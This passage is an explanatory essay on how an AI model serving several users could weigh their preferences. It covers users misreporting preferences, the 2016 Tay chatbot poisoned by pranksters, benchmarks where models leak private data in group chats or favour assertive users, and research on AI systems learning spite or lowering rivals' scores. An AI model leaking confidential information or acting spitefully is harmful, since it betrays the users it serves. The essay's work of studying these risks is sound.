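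So Ben's −0.5 may be a response to the quarrel over the deposit rather than a lasting fact about him. If Carl pays him back, it may rise to zero within a week. If the assistant then kept adding half of Carl's well-being to Ben's utility to cancel the grudge, it would give Carl an effective weight of 1.5, and Ben could fairly complain. The assistant therefore needs to update its estimate regularly by asking Ben more questions about how he feels about Carl, and avoiding those questions might reasonably matter more to Ben than getting a new kitchen.

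### Restating a grudge as an inconvenience

Updating works only if Ben answers honestly, and a filter gives him a reason not to. Suppose the assistant asks each flatmate how much each plan would improve their own life, and ignores everything else. With honest answers, Q wins by 10 to 8. But Ben can change the result without mentioning Carl. He can say that the low worktops hurt his back and that the kitchen is worth 7 units to him, which makes P the winner by 11 to 10. Or he can say that the builders' drilling outside his door would give him migraines, a loss of 3 units, which lowers Q's score to 7, below P's 8.

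Ben would gain 4 units by lying even if he had no feelings about anyone else, so the filter creates only part of this temptation. But the friendship and the grudge raise the gain to 11, and under the filter he has no honest way to express them.

People can also use Ng's distinction between feeling and merely wanting to disguise external preferences as personal ones. If the assistant disregards Ben's wish that Carl stay awake but counts any misery Ben feels when Carl sleeps well, Ben has an incentive to report misery. He may even be telling the truth, since people can work themselves up about a neighbour, and a rule that rewards distress gives them little reason to calm down.

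Researchers have studied the general problem of users who mislead an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends Russell's assistance game to several people. In the one-person game, the person benefits from teaching the machine what they want. When there are several people, the machine maximises a combination of their utilities, but each person wants it to maximise their own, so they may benefit from giving it a false impression of their preferences.

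Their impossibility result comes from a theorem by Allan Gibbard. A method is straightforward if each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. If people may have any preferences, every straightforward method either allows only two possible outcomes, lets one person alone determine the result, or is a random mixture of methods of these two kinds. A majority vote between P and Q is of the first kind and gives nobody a reason to lie, but Carl loses it by 2 to 1.

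A second *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows how a user would exploit a standard learning method. The machine watches each person perform a task, finds the goals that best explain all the performances together, and acts on them. A strategic user pretends to like or dislike something more than they do, to pull the average towards what they want. A computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration. In the first paper's test on a small grid, whether misleading the machine helped depended on the other person's tastes. Fickinger and colleagues compare this kind of exaggeration with what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

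### Can payments or effort keep users honest?

The best-known remedy is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. Fickinger and colleagues mention the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which does this when people can make payments and value money in a simple way. In the flat, if Ben's report changes the decision from Q to P, Carl loses 10 and Ana gains 4, so Ben must pay 6. The money has to leave the flat, because paying it to the others could give them reasons to lie. If Ben cared only about cooking, he would be paying 6 for a kitchen worth 4 to him, so he would tell the truth.

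The Ben with the grudge would pay, because he gains 11 units of all-in utility and ends up 5 ahead after the payment. The mechanism makes him report truthfully how much he wants the kitchen in total, but the filter was meant to separate that total into personal and external preferences.

No scheme can solve this completely. If the assistant treats keen cooks better than people with grudges, Ben can say and do whatever a keen cook would, and he will unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The questions that separated the two Bens earlier would stop working once the first Ben understood what they were for.

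Still, imitation can leave the imitator worse off. Fickinger and colleagues study users who have to live with the consequences of their own demonstrations. If users care enough about those consequences compared with what the machine does later, they do best by demonstrating honestly, whatever method is used to combine their preferences. Even when they care less, the consequences can reduce manipulation. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, a third of a voter's possible preferences are open to manipulation when the vote has no direct consequences for the voter. The share falls to a ninth when voters care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the group's decision.

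This suggests that the assistant should look at how often Ben cooks instead of asking him what the kitchen is worth. To pass for a keen cook, he would have to spend his evenings making dinners he doesn't want. Cooking also mostly affects Ben himself, so his cooking habits are better evidence of his personal preferences than his opinion of Carl's soundproofing is. But he may be willing to cook for a few weeks to gain 11 units, and habits are poor evidence about things a person has never had the chance to do.

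The assistant can also make false claims less rewarding. It can check claims about noise or allergies. And if claiming a migraine would get Ben earplugs rather than the kitchen, he has little reason to invent one. But people whose claims are true may then get too little.

### What current assistants do

Commercial assistants cannot yet apply such a filter. They follow rules and trained judgement rather than an explicit sum of their users' utilities, so there is no stored number for Ben's feelings about Carl that a developer could delete.

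Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, come closest to connecting the theory with these systems. They cite Fickinger and colleagues for the idea of a single agent with several principals, and write down a weighted sum of users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. But they fix the weights and utilities in advance in their tests, and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. They test whether 26 language models can follow explicit rules in three situations.

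- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue, and the model has to follow the higher authority. Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%.
- **Confidential information.** The model guards something like a salary database, which only some users may see. Privacy tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.
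- **Scheduling.** The model has to find a meeting time that suits everybody who must attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time.

None of these tests requires a model to judge why one user wants something for another. Some of the difficulty comes from how people's messages reach the model. Yang and colleagues tested systems that had no separate roles for different users, so they put everyone's requests into a single user's message, with names attached. They warn that without a clear rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively. This could help a user who hides a grudge behind a convincing personal reason, such as a bad back.

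Learning people's motives also creates a privacy problem. *MuPPET* (2026) gives an assistant background knowledge about its users and places it in a group conversation, where everybody sees every reply. Assistants leaked substantially more private information there than in one-to-one tests. The assistant has to judge whether each fact is suitable for each person present, so five facts and four readers require 20 judgements. If an assistant had worked out how Ben feels about Carl, Ben would be unlikely to want that shared in the flat's group chat.

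*IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how models handle data about more than one person, when those people may disagree about sharing it. If Ana wants to post a photo of herself and Ben, and Ben objects, each has a personal preference about their own image that is also a preference about what the other may do. The assistant couldn't work out what to do with the photo just by deleting all external preferences.

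ChatGPT's group chats avoid some of these problems by limiting the information available to the assistant. They neither use nor create personal memories, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Group Chats Worldwide for Up to 20 People*, so what Ben has told ChatGPT about Carl in private stays out of the shared conversation. This protects Ben's privacy, but it also removes evidence the assistant could have used to recognise his grudge.

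### Developers' rules about other people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command: rules that nobody can override, then OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's, the user's, and finally defaults that the context can change. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but applied literally to three flatmates who all count as users, it would give the decision to whoever spoke last.

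The document's example of a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm is a request for help in harming another person. The rules that nobody can override cover serious matters such as physical harm and illegal acts, and Ben's hope that Carl will sleep badly is far less serious. If Ben asks for the kitchen without giving his reasons, his request contains nothing to refuse.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes the company as wanting models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic says its constitution guides Claude models in helping different "principals", namely the company itself, businesses that build on its models, and end users. When priorities conflict, acting ethically generally comes before being helpful to users.

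The constitution also distinguishes principals from other people whose interests Claude should consider, and recognises users' right to decide matters within their own lives. That right is close to Sen's minimal liberalism and would probably protect Carl's horror films. The distinction is awkward in a shared flat, because Carl is both a principal and the person Ben's request would affect. Claude has to weigh Carl's interests when Ben asks for something, and also act on Carl's own instructions. A general duty to consider both men doesn't settle how much Ben's friendship with Ana should count when there is money for only one job.

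### Keeping spite out of training data

A model that relies on trained judgement may also pick up bad judgement from the people who train it. Imitation is one way an AI system could become spiteful, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. If the people who provide examples often retaliate when it does them no good, a model trained to copy them, or to infer what they want, may learn to value retaliation for its own sake. The Center therefore proposes filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and telling the people who give demonstrations what to avoid.

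Selection, as well as feedback, could produce spiteful preferences. If developers train several AI systems together and keep whichever scores highest, a system can win by lowering the others' scores. The report suggests selecting on absolute scores instead.

The filter must also recognise spite. Developers may want a system that sometimes punishes uncooperative behaviour, since one that never does could be easy to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk says researchers still need good tests for telling justified punishment from spite. Human data make this harder, because people make mistakes that look hostile. Negotiators, for instance, often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, and so turn down offers that would have helped both.

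The report rates its proposals only moderately more likely to help than to harm. A system with a reputation for being less spiteful may get worse offers from its rivals, though the report says this effect is likely to be small. Its recommendation to filter feedback also has the problem of the two Bens, because the training data record only which reply a rater preferred. A rater who prefers the reply that humiliates a rude customer may enjoy the humiliation, or may believe that rude customers need a firm answer.
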